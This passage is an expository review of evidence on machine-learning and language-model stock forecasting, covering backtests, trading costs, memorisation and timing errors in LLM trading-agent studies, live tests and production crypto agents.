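A high score on this measure may partly reflect a small portfolio. Adding 14 variables to a regression raises its R² even if they are pure noise, and the increase is larger when there are fewer stocks. For a firm that changed its holdings of 60 stocks, noise would raise R² by about 14/59, or 0.24, on average. The average score in the study was 0.26. The test for adoption corrects for this, but the main estimates of performance use the uncorrected score. If firms with few stocks happened to do well after 2022, the study could wrongly attribute some of their performance to generative AI.

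The researchers also calculated returns from the stocks each firm reported holding at the end of a quarter. These returns leave out fees, trading costs, short positions and trades the firm reversed within the quarter. They indicate how well the firms chose stocks, but clients may have earned less.

Prices responded as the competition argument predicts. After earnings announcements, the shares that AI-reliant hedge funds held most heavily moved more immediately and drifted less over the following three months. In 2022 these shares also had a wider gap between buying and selling prices, especially on announcement days. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone better informed. By 2024 the extra gap on announcement days had disappeared, perhaps because most hedge funds now had the same tool.

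### How both results can be true

Most of the AI-driven funds used machine learning to trade broad markets, and their advantage took years to fade, whereas the ChatGPT study covers only the first nine quarters of a new tool for analyzing individual companies. Both results would fit Kahra and colleagues' idea of a "honeymoon" period, in which a new method earns money until enough others adopt it. The Sharpe ratio of a strategy that used ChatGPT to interpret news headlines also fell as such tools spread.

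Firms that use a tool can also keep outperforming those that don't after their own profits have disappeared. Suppose equally large funds trade only with one another, so their average alpha is zero before costs, and those that use AI always earn 3 percentage points more than those that don't. If 20 percent of the funds use it, their alpha is 2.4 percent and the others' is −0.6 percent. If 60 percent use it, the figures are 1.2 and −1.8 percent. If 95 percent use it, their alpha is only 0.15 percent, which the cost of the tool could easily exceed, but a fund that gave it up would fall to −2.85 percent.

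## Machine learning on prices and company data

Forecasts of the whole market are limited by a shortage of data, however large the model. A forecaster who compares individual stocks has millions of observations, because every company adds a new return each month. This forecaster also needs to predict only which stocks will do better than others, not whether the market will rise.

### How a model ranks stocks

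Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, set the standard for later work. They studied almost 30,000 US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016 and described each one with 94 characteristics, such as its size, past returns, trading volume and asset growth. Every month they ranked the stocks on each characteristic and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1, so a company of median size scores 0 on size. They also multiplied each characteristic by eight measures of the economy, such as the Treasury bill rate, because a pattern may be stronger when interest rates are high, for example. The characteristics, these products and 74 industry labels make 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 inputs. To avoid using figures before they were public, they waited at least four months before using quarterly accounts and at least six before using annual ones.

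A single formula $g$ turns the inputs $z_{i,t}$ of any stock $i$ into a forecast of its return above the risk-free rate:

$$E_t[r_{i,t+1}] = g(z_{i,t})$$

In a linear regression, $g$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if negative. With enough units, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. In the network that Gu and colleagues examined most closely, last month's returns tended to reverse most strongly among small companies, and momentum was strongest among large ones.

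To forecast 1987 returns, "Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning" estimated each model on data from 1957 to 1974. It used data from 1975 to 1986 for validation, which means choosing settings such as the amount of shrinkage by checking forecasts against returns not used in the estimation. For each later year through 2016, it added one year to the training data and moved the validation window forward by one year.

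At the end of each month they sorted the stocks by forecast return, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. They tested value-weighted portfolios and equal-weighted portfolios, which put as much money into a tiny company as into a large one. The table shows results for 1987 to 2016, before trading costs.

| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|
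| Regression on all 920 inputs | −3.46% | |
| Regression on size, valuation and momentum | 0.16% | 0.61 |
| Regression on a few averages of the inputs | 0.26% | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.81 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, four layers | 0.39% | 1.35 |

The regression on all 920 inputs fitted noise and did much worse than a forecast of zero. The neural networks did best, but their lead in accuracy is uncertain. A test of whether the three-layer network forecast better than the regression on averages gave a statistic of only 1.19. The best Sharpe ratio in the table also slightly overstates the method's performance. When Gu and colleagues chose a model each year by its accuracy in the validation period, as an investor would have had to, the ratio was 1.23.

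### How a tiny R² becomes a large profit

An R² of 0.4 percent is almost useless for a single stock. Suppose that monthly returns differ across stocks with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and that a model explains 0.4 percent of this variance. Its forecasts then have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.004 = 0.95 percent. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom tenth averages the same distance below it. The expected gap between the two groups is therefore

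$$2 \times 1.755 \times 0.95\% \approx 3.3\% \text{ a month}$$

Even so, a stock from the top group would beat one from the bottom group in only 56 percent of months. An investor who bought the top stock and shorted the bottom one would have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.54. With 100 stocks on each side, the ratio would be 5.4 if the unpredictable parts of the stocks' returns were unrelated to each other.

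In practice those parts are related, because stocks with similar characteristics tend to rise and fall together. The four-layer network's equal-weighted portfolio earned 3.3 percent a month, with about 620 stocks on each side, but its Sharpe ratio was 2.45, which is still very high for a strategy based on public data.

The R² figures themselves say less about ranking skill than they seem to, because they compare the forecasts with a forecast of zero. Suppose the shares of large companies beat cash by an average of 0.7 percent a month, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Someone who forecast 0.7 percent for all of them would have an R² of about 0.5 percent without being able to tell one company from another. (Gu and colleagues avoided each stock's own past average as a benchmark because it is so noisy that it would have raised every R² by about 3 percentage points.)

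The three-layer neural network had an R² of 0.70 percent among the 1,000 largest companies and 0.45 percent among the 1,000 smallest. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't just exploit small, illiquid stocks. But much of the higher figure could come from predicting that large companies would rise on average, which wouldn't help a portfolio that buys some stocks and shorts others.

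### What a real investor could not have had

The models in the backtest had information that investors lacked at the time. For example, one of the 94 characteristics is the change in a company's inventories, which the models could use from 1987, fifteen years before the article on inventory growth appeared.

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, removed this advantage by mechanically building more than 18,000 signals from the items in company accounts, whether or not the signals had appeared in a journal. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on the whole set. Nusret Cakici and three colleagues tested eight models using 153 characteristics, varying company size, the years and the forecast horizon. CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting* summarizes their results, which are alphas before costs for portfolios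 that buy the top fifth of stocks and short the bottom fifth.

The table puts these results beside those of Gu and colleagues. The samples and methods differ, so the losses can't be added up.

| Change | Sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the smallest companies | Gu and colleagues, 1987–2016, equal-weighted | Sharpe 2.45 | Sharpe 1.69 |
| Weight companies by market value | Gu and colleagues, 1987–2016 | Sharpe 2.45 | Sharpe 1.35 |
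| Charge an assumed 0.5% of the amount traded | Gu and colleagues, 1987–2016, value-weighted | Sharpe 1.35 | Sharpe 0.97 |
| Replace published predictors with raw accounting signals | Li and colleagues, 1987–2019, equal-weighted | Sharpe 2.21 to 2.81 | Sharpe 0.74 to 1.16 |
| Forecast a year ahead instead of a month | Cakici and colleagues, data for 1972–2020 | Alpha 10.2% to 19.2% | Alpha 4.1% to 9.8% |
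| Keep only large companies and 2001–2020 | Cakici and colleagues, annual forecasts | Alpha 4.1% to 9.8% | Alpha −3.7% to −0.4% |

Replacing the published predictors with raw signals cut the Sharpe ratio by more than half. Li and colleagues used the same kinds of model on both sets of inputs, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the drop. In value-weighted portfolios, boosted trees trained on the raw signals had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.30.

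Hindsight probably explains only part of this loss. The most useful predictors in the earlier study were recent price trends, followed by measures of liquidity and volatility, none of which can be calculated from company accounts. When Li and colleagues instead trained boosted trees on each stock's last 120 monthly returns, the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio was 1.77, about the same as the 1.73 they achieved with the published predictors. Without the latest month, the ratio fell to 1.04. A strategy that bets on last month's returns reversing has to trade frequently, and among small stocks some of the apparent reversal may only reflect recorded prices moving between the buying and selling price.

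A much simpler method also did better on the accounting signals. Each year, Li and colleagues ranked the 18,000 signals by the t-statistic of their past alphas, then followed the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. The Sharpe ratio was 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with value weights, so investors didn't need academic journals to find profitable patterns in accounts. This agrees with the evidence that mined ratios lasted about as well as published predictors. But testing 18,000 signals every year took computing power, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may not have had the computers or algorithms for their machine-learning strategies. The early profits are therefore weak evidence against efficiency under Timmermann and Granger's definition.

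### Small companies and trading costs

The forecasts change quickly, so the portfolios trade a lot. The four-layer network's value-weighted portfolio had a turnover of 127 percent a month. If trading costs 0.5 percent of the amount traded, the monthly return of 2.26 percent falls by 0.63 percentage points. The strategy breaks even at a cost of about 1.8 percent. Trading costs affect the equal-weighted portfolio more because it holds so many tiny companies. At an average cost of 2 percent, its Sharpe ratio would fall from 2.45 to 0.77.

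Trading costs depend on who is trading. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, cite a large record of institutional trades whose costs were lower than several academic estimates, at least for some investment styles. The calculations above all exclude the fee for borrowing shares to short, which can be high for the stocks with the lowest predicted returns.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that profits from machine learning fell considerably when they left out very small companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced the profits further. But they also found that buying stocks based on deep-learning signals was profitable, including in recent years.

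Vitor Azevedo, Christopher Hoegner and Mihail Velikov combined several of these corrections. According to LeCompte's *Profitable Machine Learning Stock Picking Strategies?*, they gave nine models up to 320 predictors, adding each one only after its publication, and tested the models from 2005 to 2021. They estimated trading costs by multiplying turnover by a measure based on the gap between buying and selling prices. They concluded that the more complex models remained profitable. This is better evidence than a backtest that uses hindsight and ignores costs, but their cost estimate leaves out the price movement that a large order causes, so it is more accurate for a small investor than for a large fund.

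Newer models may recover some of the performance that these corrections remove. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026) excludes the smallest companies and reports Sharpe ratios for 1987 to 2016 of 1.50 with value weights and 1.98 with equal weights. The four-layer network's comparable ratio with equal weights is 1.69.

The results for large companies in later years are much worse. In the study by Cakici and colleagues, all eight models had negative alphas for these companies in that period when they forecast a year ahead. Annual forecasts miss short-lived patterns, so monthly ones may have done better. But Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, found a similar decline with daily forecasts. For each of the 27 years through 2024, Döbelt trained a network on S&P 500 stocks from the previous three years. The network used the past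 60 days of returns to predict whether each stock would beat the median stock the next day. No year after 2008 came close to the profits of the late 1990s, except to some extent 2020. According to the competition argument, patterns should fade first in the stocks of large companies like these.

### Live forecasts

In all of these studies, researchers designed their models after the returns were known. The M6 competition, organized by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, collected predictions beforehand. In twelve four-week rounds from March 2022 to February 2023, 163 teams forecast the relative returns of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds and submitted a portfolio of them. Teams could use any method, including machine learning.

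Each team estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark assigned 20 percent to every fifth, which requires no knowledge of the assets. Only about a quarter of the teams forecast more accurately than the benchmark, and fewer than a third chose a portfolio with a better return relative to its risk than an equal investment in all 100 assets.

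The portfolio result is weak evidence about any one team, because a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about 16 percent of years. The forecasting result is stronger evidence, since each team made 1,200 forecasts. Still, the competition covered only 100 well-known assets, which offer fewer opportunities to use ranking skill than the thousands of small companies in a backtest.

### Funds that trade in line with the models

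Researchers can also check whether funds that hold the stocks a model favors earn more than other funds. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a three-layer network on the inputs used by Gu and colleagues, plus measures from company filings, earnings calls and 697 million news articles. A hypothetical portfolio that bought the network's top tenth of stocks and shorted its bottom tenth had an alpha of 27.8 percent a year.

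They then measured how closely each US mutual fund followed the network's forecasts:

$$A = \sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the fund's weight in stock $i$, $b_i$ is the stock's weight in the index the fund most resembles, and $s_i$ is a score from −5 for the tenth of stocks the network ranks lowest to +5 for the tenth it ranks highest. A fund that holds 4 percentage points more than its index in the top tenth and 4 points less in the bottom tenth scores 0.04 × 5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.40. The median fund scores about zero. The score at the 80th percentile rose from about 0.20 in the early 2000s to nearly 0.45 in 2022.

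The study covered 5,024 funds over the two decades to 2022. The tenth of funds with the highest scores had alphas of 1.1 to 1.4 percent a year in the following quarter and beat the lowest tenth by 2.4 to 2.9 percent. Roughly half the gap came from the poor results of funds that traded against the forecasts. The alphas are before expenses, which averaged about 1.1 percent a year in the top group, so investors in those funds kept at most 0.3 percent. Unlike the AI analyst's gains, these are returns on portfolios that managers actually held.

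Hu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a fund uses machine learning, and some of their evidence supports this. Funds that describe themselves as AI funds scored about one standard deviation higher than other funds of the same style, and fund companies with more AI specialists also scored higher. But the top group replaced only 57.5 percent of its holdings in a year, while the portfolios in the earlier study turned over more than 100 percent a month. The share of AI specialists also stopped predicting performance once Hu and colleagues took the alignment score into account. They attribute this to specialists who work on tasks other than investing.

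A simpler explanation is that many of these managers chose similar stocks by ordinary methods. High-scoring funds leaned towards cheap stocks and had less volatile returns. The study adjusted for exposure to the market, company size, valuation, momentum and liquidity, but not for the well-known tendency of profitable companies' stocks to earn higher returns. It is therefore fairly good evidence that the forecasts contained useful information about stocks that large funds can hold, but weaker evidence that machine learning improved the managers' decisions.

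### Mispricing, costs or risk

Gu and colleagues call every expected return above the risk-free rate a "risk premium", so their use of the term does not establish whether risk made the returns predictable. Known risks explain little of the profit, since the four-layer network's value-weighted portfolio still had an alpha of 1.76 percent a month, with a t-statistic of 6.0, after adjusting for six common factors. By the Hansen-Jagannathan bound, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 1.35 could be a reward for risk only if the value of an extra dollar to investors had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

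The timing of the profits also counts against risk as the main explanation. Among mutual funds, Hu and colleagues found that a given alignment score predicted about five times as much extra return when expected market volatility was above its median as when it was below. Investors usually value money more in turbulent markets, so they should accept a lower average return from a strategy that pays off then. However, the same value-weighted portfolio lost 33 percent in its worst month, which would have led many clients to withdraw their money.

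Mispricing that is expensive to correct fits more of the evidence. Avramov and colleagues found that the models picked stocks that are also mispriced according to most known anomalies, and that the profits were largest where trading is difficult. The model of competition also predicts larger profits there, because patterns persist when they are expensive to trade on.

Returns among large companies are easier to reconcile with efficient markets. Boosted trees trained on raw accounting signals had a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 for these companies, below the S&P 500's 0.51 from 1987 to 2016. An ordinary reward for risk could explain a ratio that low, and so could trading costs that the backtest left out.

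## Language models that read public news and trade

Models that rank stocks usually use numbers, such as past returns and accounting ratios, but much public information is text. A large language model learns to predict the next word in large collections of writing, and it can interpret a news story without special training in finance. If investors are slow to understand the news, such a model might forecast returns from news that is already public.

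### Headlines scored by ChatGPT

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested language models on headlines about 4,123 US stocks. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the headlines run from October 2021 to May 2024. The main model, GPT-4, was trained on text up to September 2021, so it could not have read about what happened next. For each headline, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price.

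The answers predicted two separate price movements. Suppose a share closes at 50 dollars and the company announces a large contract that evening. The share opens at 52 dollars the next morning and rises to 52.20 by the end of the day. A model that classifies the contract as good news has correctly predicted the jump from 50 to 52, but a trader who waited for the headline could not have bought at 50 and could have gained only the later 20 cents.

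GPT-4 predicted the direction of the first reaction correctly on 93.3 percent of days for overnight headlines and on 88.8 percent for headlines during the trading day. These percentages count the days on which the portfolio as a whole moved as predicted, so GPT-4 could have been right about far fewer than nine stocks in ten. If 100 stocks had news each day and their price movements were otherwise unrelated, a model that was right about 55 percent of the stocks would get the portfolio's direction right on about 90 percent of days.

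The drift lasted one or two days. A portfolio that bought stocks with good overnight news and shorted those with bad news earned an average of 34 basis points a day before trading costs. If the portfolio holds one dollar of shares on each side and opens and closes every position daily, it trades four dollars a day, so a cost of 8.5 basis points per dollar traded would erase the profit. The drift was strongest among small companies, which are expensive to trade, and after bad news, which a trader can exploit only by shorting. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that the strategy is feasible only for traders with very low costs, such as market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell.

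Prices adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but more slowly to news that takes more interpretation, such as share dealings by a company's own executives or presentations at specialist conferences. GPT-4 had some of its largest advantages over the older GPT-3.5 in these slower categories. Over the whole period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 2.97 with GPT-4, 1.66 with GPT-3.5, and negative with most of the simplest of the study's 12 models. These results fit the competition argument, in which a pattern survives where few traders can do the analysis or where trading on it is expensive.

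The strategy became less profitable over time. The last column below gives a rough standard error, which depends mainly on the length of the period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this only "suggestive evidence" that the spread of language models removed the pattern, because the claim is hard to test. The strategy did worse during years in which more people used ChatGPT, but many other things changed in those years too. The timing also weakens the explanation, because the largest fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. The fall from 2022 to 2023, when ChatGPT use spread, could be due to chance. A faster decline for the kinds of stocks or news that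 ChatGPT users traded most would be stronger evidence.

### How a test can overstate skill

In later studies, language models make trades as well as read the news. Researchers call such a system an agent. It collects prices and news, uses the model to choose what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Many published agents have beaten the market in backtests, but *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found serious gaps in their reporting. None fully documented when the information became available, what the model might have memorized, how the researchers chose the stocks, the trading costs, or how they settled on the final version of the agent.

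Errors in the timing of news can by themselves create a false profit in a backtest. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gives the example of a headline that appears at 16:05, five minutes after the US market closes. Many databases list it under that day's date. A backtest that matches headlines and prices by date then buys at the 16:00 close, before the news was published, and gains the whole overnight jump in price.

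Wang measured the effect on 2026 data with a simple trading rule. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and shorts it after a miss or a cut.

| How headlines are matched to prices | Profit per trade, all headlines | Profit per trade, headlines after the close |
|---|---|---|
| By date, trading at that day's close | 32.0 basis points | 103.0 basis points |
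| By minute, trading at the next open | −6.7 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

All of the apparent profit came from the 178 headlines published after the close, and the other headlines together lost money. The same error affects studies of particular kinds of news. Matching by date made bad earnings news seem to predict a further loss of 0.79 percent relative to the market by the next day's close. The loss was 0.08 percent when measured from the next open, when someone could have traded on the news.

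A second problem is that a model tested on simulated trades in 2022 may have been trained on text about that year. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training ended.

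A model's memory can influence its trades even when researchers supply only prices. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the model Step-3.5-Flash the real codes and price data of Chinese stocks. It justified buying the chipmaker SMIC partly by citing a jump on 18 October, a date not in the data. The model still traded when it had only the stock codes, losing 0.16 percent, but it kept its money in cash when the researchers replaced the codes with meaningless labels.

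However, memorizing data from a period doesn't always improve a model's forecasts for it. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when it was given the companies' names. The possibility of memorization is therefore a reason to distrust a profitable backtest, but not proof that the profit came from it. It is safest to test a model only on events after its training, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did, but every new model then has only a short test period.

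Agents can also look skilled because of how much of the market they hold. The S&P 500 lost 18.6 percent in 2022, so an agent that kept half its money in Treasury bills and half in an index fund would have lost only about 9 percent without any skill at choosing stocks. The list of available stocks can also make an agent look skilled. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today, a list that nobody could have known in January 2020. An equal investment in all of them would have returned 40.1 percent that year, against 17.2 percent for the index.

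Finally, a single run is weak evidence of how well an agent trades, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random settings ended with returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 differed by only 8.7 points. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trade US shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for 30 days. Pairs of models swapped places in the return ranking 19 to 29 times, depending on how the agents were set up.

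Choosing the best version of an agent after seeing its results adds the problem of multiple testing. According to Xu and colleagues, the risk setting for FinMem, a well-known agent, was chosen because it gave the highest return in the test period itself.

### A live ranking of the Russell 1000

A live test avoids the problems of memory and timing because the model answers before the outcomes occur. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, ran one from April 2025 to January 2026. Each night they asked a leading US language model to search the web and rate every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, from −5 to +5. They don't name the model, but they always used its latest version. By January they had nearly 156,000 ratings.

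They then simulated buying the 20 highest-rated stocks at the next morning's opening price, weighting them by market value, and holding them until the following morning. This portfolio gained about 50 percent in nine months, compared with about 26 percent for the index. After adjusting for six common risk factors, they report a daily alpha of 18.4 basis points (adding up to about 46 percent a year) with a t-statistic of 2.46, and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43.

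Only the very highest ratings were informative. The top 100 stocks had an alpha of about 12 basis points a day, but stocks ranked around 100th had almost none. The 20 lowest-rated stocks did not do reliably worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is consistent across sources, whereas companies try to disguise bad news and people on social media encourage one another to buy after a fall. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the opposite, more drift after bad news, but much of that drift came from small companies outside the Russell 1000.

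This is the best evidence so far that a language model can profitably choose large, heavily traded stocks. The average gap between buying and selling prices was about 1.6 basis points, so even replacing 57 percent of the portfolio every day would cost much less than the reported alpha. But there are several reasons for caution.

The paper seems to combine two versions of its analysis. Its text gives an alpha of 18.4 basis points, but its regression tables, which cover 158 trading days, give 33.4 basis points with a t-statistic of 2.96 and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. Neither version has a t-statistic above 3, the threshold Harvey and colleagues recommend for a new pattern. Chen and Pu also tried several portfolio sizes and forecast periods.

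The adjustment for risk may also be wrong. Chen and Pu estimate that the portfolio moved only about 0.3 times as much as the market. This is implausibly low for a value-weighted portfolio when the model gave its highest average ratings to Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft. A likely reason is that they measure returns from one morning to the next, while the standard published risk factors run from close to close. Comparing returns over different hours understates a portfolio's exposure to the market, which overstates its alpha when the market is rising.

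If the portfolio actually moved 1.3 times as much as the market, the extra exposure would account for about 10 of the 18.4 basis points, because the index beat cash by roughly 0.1 percent a day over these months. The remaining 8 would still be a high return if it lasted, but it would be hard to distinguish from luck with only nine months of data.

The model also gave varying answers to the same questions. When Chen and Pu repeated the questions about 350 times for each of 30 stocks, the single ratings used in the main test had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average ratings. Some of the daily turnover may therefore reflect randomness in the answers instead of news. Averaging several answers would reduce this noise and might improve the forecasts. Chen and Pu are still collecting ratings, which will make the test more informative.

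### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang tested six small and medium-sized models as trading agents, in a way other researchers can repeat. Each agent traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. Once a week, after the market closed, the agent received recent prices, technical indicators and up to three already published headlines for each stock. It could hold up to ten stocks. The simulator carried out the agent's orders at the next open and charged trading costs.

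None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha after Wang adjusted for the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent. A single run's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5 percent would need about eight years of trading to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance on average. The average over all the runs is much stronger evidence, and it makes a substantial positive alpha unlikely for these agents as a group.

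Wang also scored the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales by comparing each result with what the agent would have earned by trading a random stock from the same industry on the same day. An agent without skill should average 50, and a perfect one should score 100. The agents averaged 54. The stocks they sold beat the market by 0.32 percent over the next five days, so they tended to sell too early. In 2020 they cut their shareholdings from 69 percent of their money at the market's peak to 14 percent at its low, and had returned to only 42 percent by the end of June.

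The five models that traded regularly all favored stocks with good headlines, especially about earnings. But among these large companies, the benchmark's score for recent news had a correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the following week. Wang removed the headlines from two of the agents, and in another test gave each stock the headlines of a different company. Their returns fell by an average of 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error are wide enough that the news could still have added 3 to 5 points to returns.

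Faster trading might have helped, but Wang's data are inconclusive on this too. In 2026, the prices of ten heavily covered stocks moved by 0.40 percent in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. Someone who bought or shorted after that hour and held until the next day's close would have earned another 0.41 percent after costs, but the t-statistic was only 1.1, which is too low to establish whether a profit was available.

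Wang's benchmark scores news with a list of positive and negative words. Scoring the headlines with GPT-5.6 Luna worked better, but the effect was small. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return from the open, with a t-statistic of 2.5. This resembles the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found, but it was much too weak to be useful. The highest-scoring stocks changed almost completely each day, so trading costs of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have erased the profit.

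### Chinese stocks without their names

The study by Zhu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, included larger models. Ten of them traded the 300 stocks of China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers replaced the stocks' names with labels and the dates with day numbers to keep the models from using what they remembered. This disguise worked well but not perfectly. When the researchers asked ten models to identify the hidden stocks, the best included the right one among five guesses 10.2 percent of the time, and none identified both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5 percent of the time.

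Five of the ten agents beat the index, which returned 36.9 percent. To see why, the researchers divided each agent's return into a part common to all stocks, a part due to styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder due to the choice of individual stocks. The table shows five of the agents, with returns in percent for the whole period, averaged over several runs.

| Model | Common | Style | Stock choice | Total | Portfolio turnover per year |
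|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 32 times |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 times |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a loss from its choice of stocks. The successful agents made their money by holding shares in a rising market and favoring stocks that had recently gone up.

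The largest losses probably overstate how badly the models chose stocks. The four agents with the worst results for stock choice also traded by far the most. Buying cost 5 basis points and selling cost 15, so replacing a portfolio 85 times in a year could cost up to 17 percent of its value. The study does not report these costs separately. Since the three parts add up to the agent's total return, the stock-choice part probably includes the costs. Trading too often is still a mistake, but a limit on trading could correct it without improving the model's forecasts.

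These agents also had only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, with no news or company accounts. The study is therefore good evidence that language models do not pick stocks well from disguised price data, but it does not test their main advantage, the ability to understand text.

### Agents that trade for their users

Thousands of agents already trade for ordinary users, mostly in cryptocurrencies. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) published the records of two groups of agents run by their own company, DX Research Group. In the first group, 3,505 agents, all using the same Qwen model, traded 12 speculative tokens with users' money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2 percent finished with a profit, but each trade cost 2.3 percent, so even a fairly good forecaster would have struggled to make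 a profit.

The second group provides a better test because its fees were low. Between June and August 2026, users created more than 500 agents to trade cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money at real prices. Nearly all the active agents used another Qwen model. By late July the agents had lost about $217,000 at a uniform fee, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. In a four-day comparison in August, 41 percent of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50 percent for a sample of human customers on the same exchange. The human sample came from a public ranking, which may have favored successful traders.

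Many of the agents' choices depended on details of the software around the model. Their screen listed the three tokens with the largest recent gains. Agents chose the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was almost identical but not listed. Their typical borrowing was the same in calm and turbulent markets because it followed a setting that the user had chosen. In the first group, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour.

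These results concern cryptocurrencies, and neither group used the strongest models available, so they are weak evidence about whether a language model can forecast share prices. But they show that an agent can lose money through position sizes, borrowing and badly timed exits even if its forecasts are no worse than chance. In the second group, 43 percent of positions were up at least 3 percent at some point within a day, and about half of those still ended in a loss.

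### Why the results differ

The studies gave different models different information and asked them to do different things.

| Study | Models | Assets | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and Tang | GPT-4 and 11 older or smaller models | 4,123 US stocks, large and small | One headline at a time |
| Chen and Pu | An unnamed leading US model, updated during the test | About 1,000 large US stocks | Anything the model found on the web |
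| Wang | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.2 3B | 56 very large US stocks | Prices and up to three headlines per stock |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven Chinese models | 300 large Chinese stocks | Disguised prices and trading volumes |
| Barton and colleagues | Mostly Qwen models | Cryptocurrencies | Market data and research tools |

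In their headline study, Lopez-Lira and Tang found most of the drift among small companies, which Wang's benchmark did not test, and their strategy had already become much less profitable by 2024. Their results and Wang's are both consistent with a market in which large companies' share prices reflect news almost immediately, while some drift remains where trading is expensive.

The profit in Chen and Pu's live ranking is harder to explain, because it came from large companies. Their model chose from more stocks than Wang's agents did. If forecasts follow a normal distribution, the top 20 of 1,000 average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 10 of 56 average about 1.5. The model could also search the whole web and revise its choices every day instead of once a week. A weak forecasting ability could therefore earn more in Chen and Pu's test than in Wang's.

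But the wider choice is not enough by itself. Daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 3 percent. If the ratings had been equally informative across all stocks, an alpha of 18.4 basis points for the top 20 would have required a correlation of about 0.025 between ratings and returns. The actual correlation was 0.00. Either the model identifies a few clear opportunities each day and its ratings of the other stocks are uninformative, or the technology companies it rated highly happened to do well in those nine months. Testing the model over a period when such companies lag the market would help distinguish between these explanations.

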